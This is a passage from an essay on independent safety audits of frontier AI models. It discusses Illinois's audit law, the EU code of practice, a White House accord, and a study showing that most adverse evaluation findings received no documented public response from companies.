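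Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, but that doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It also found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Adding another evaluator may change very little if nobody has the authority to stop a release.

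### What the rules require

Illinois has the most specific audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, its law will require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's law requires such an audit.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

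- The auditor must be competent and have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
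- The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also disclose the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The audit covers compliance with one section of the law, which mainly requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, and a company could pass by following a weak framework.

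"Catastrophic" also has a narrow meaning here. The model must contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Bad advice about pancreatic cancer would not count, no matter how many patients received it.

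The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The ban on fees tied to results removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to go easy on the company. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

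Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and suggests that they review which material legal privilege protects. A company that takes this advice seriously has reason to fix its problems before the audit, but also to put less in writing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a search for flaws. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks agree to test those models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few evaluators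 exist.

Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team and the committee should both make sure the company repairs the problems they identify.

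The accord is more explicit about repair than the audit rules in Illinois, where the auditor recommends improvements but the company doesn't have to adopt them. But the accord is only two pages long and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

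Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap, since the accord would let a company hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work.

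### Do findings lead to repair?

*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests are rigorous and the results inform decisions. The best evidence on whether results inform decisions is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

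Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They looked for a public response from the company that was specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

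The study counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding, so companies may have addressed some of the 154 findings without a counted response. A company might have repaired a flaw without announcing it, perhaps to avoid telling attackers how the new safeguard works, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. It might also have already known about the flaw and been working on it, or removed it by accident while retraining the model for another purpose. If companies quietly repaired half of the 154, they dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

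The true figure could also be lower than the public record shows, because a documented response may not have worked. The study measures what companies disclosed, which is only loosely related to what they fixed. Casper is not neutral about oversight, since he has argued for giving auditors deeper access, but another team could check the count against the same public reports.

When a company repairs a flaw but doesn't say so, evaluators don't know what to retest, and a rival whose model has the same flaw can't learn from the solution. A hospital choosing a model can't tell whether the flaw was repaired or ignored. Governments did not make up for companies' silence. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

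*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal from the same month, would make repair part of the audit. A company would send a record of what it changed and why to the verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and look for new problems the repair might have caused. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. If a product runs on another company's model, each company would see the findings about its own part without learning the other's secrets.

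The medical chatbot company could adopt much of this without waiting for a law. For each serious flaw, it could name the person responsible for the repair, set a deadline and record the reason if it decides to do nothing. It could then spend part of its $30,000 reserve to bring the doctors back. They would repeat the old questions and add new ones on the same subjects, in case the engineers had corrected only the answers they knew the doctors would check.
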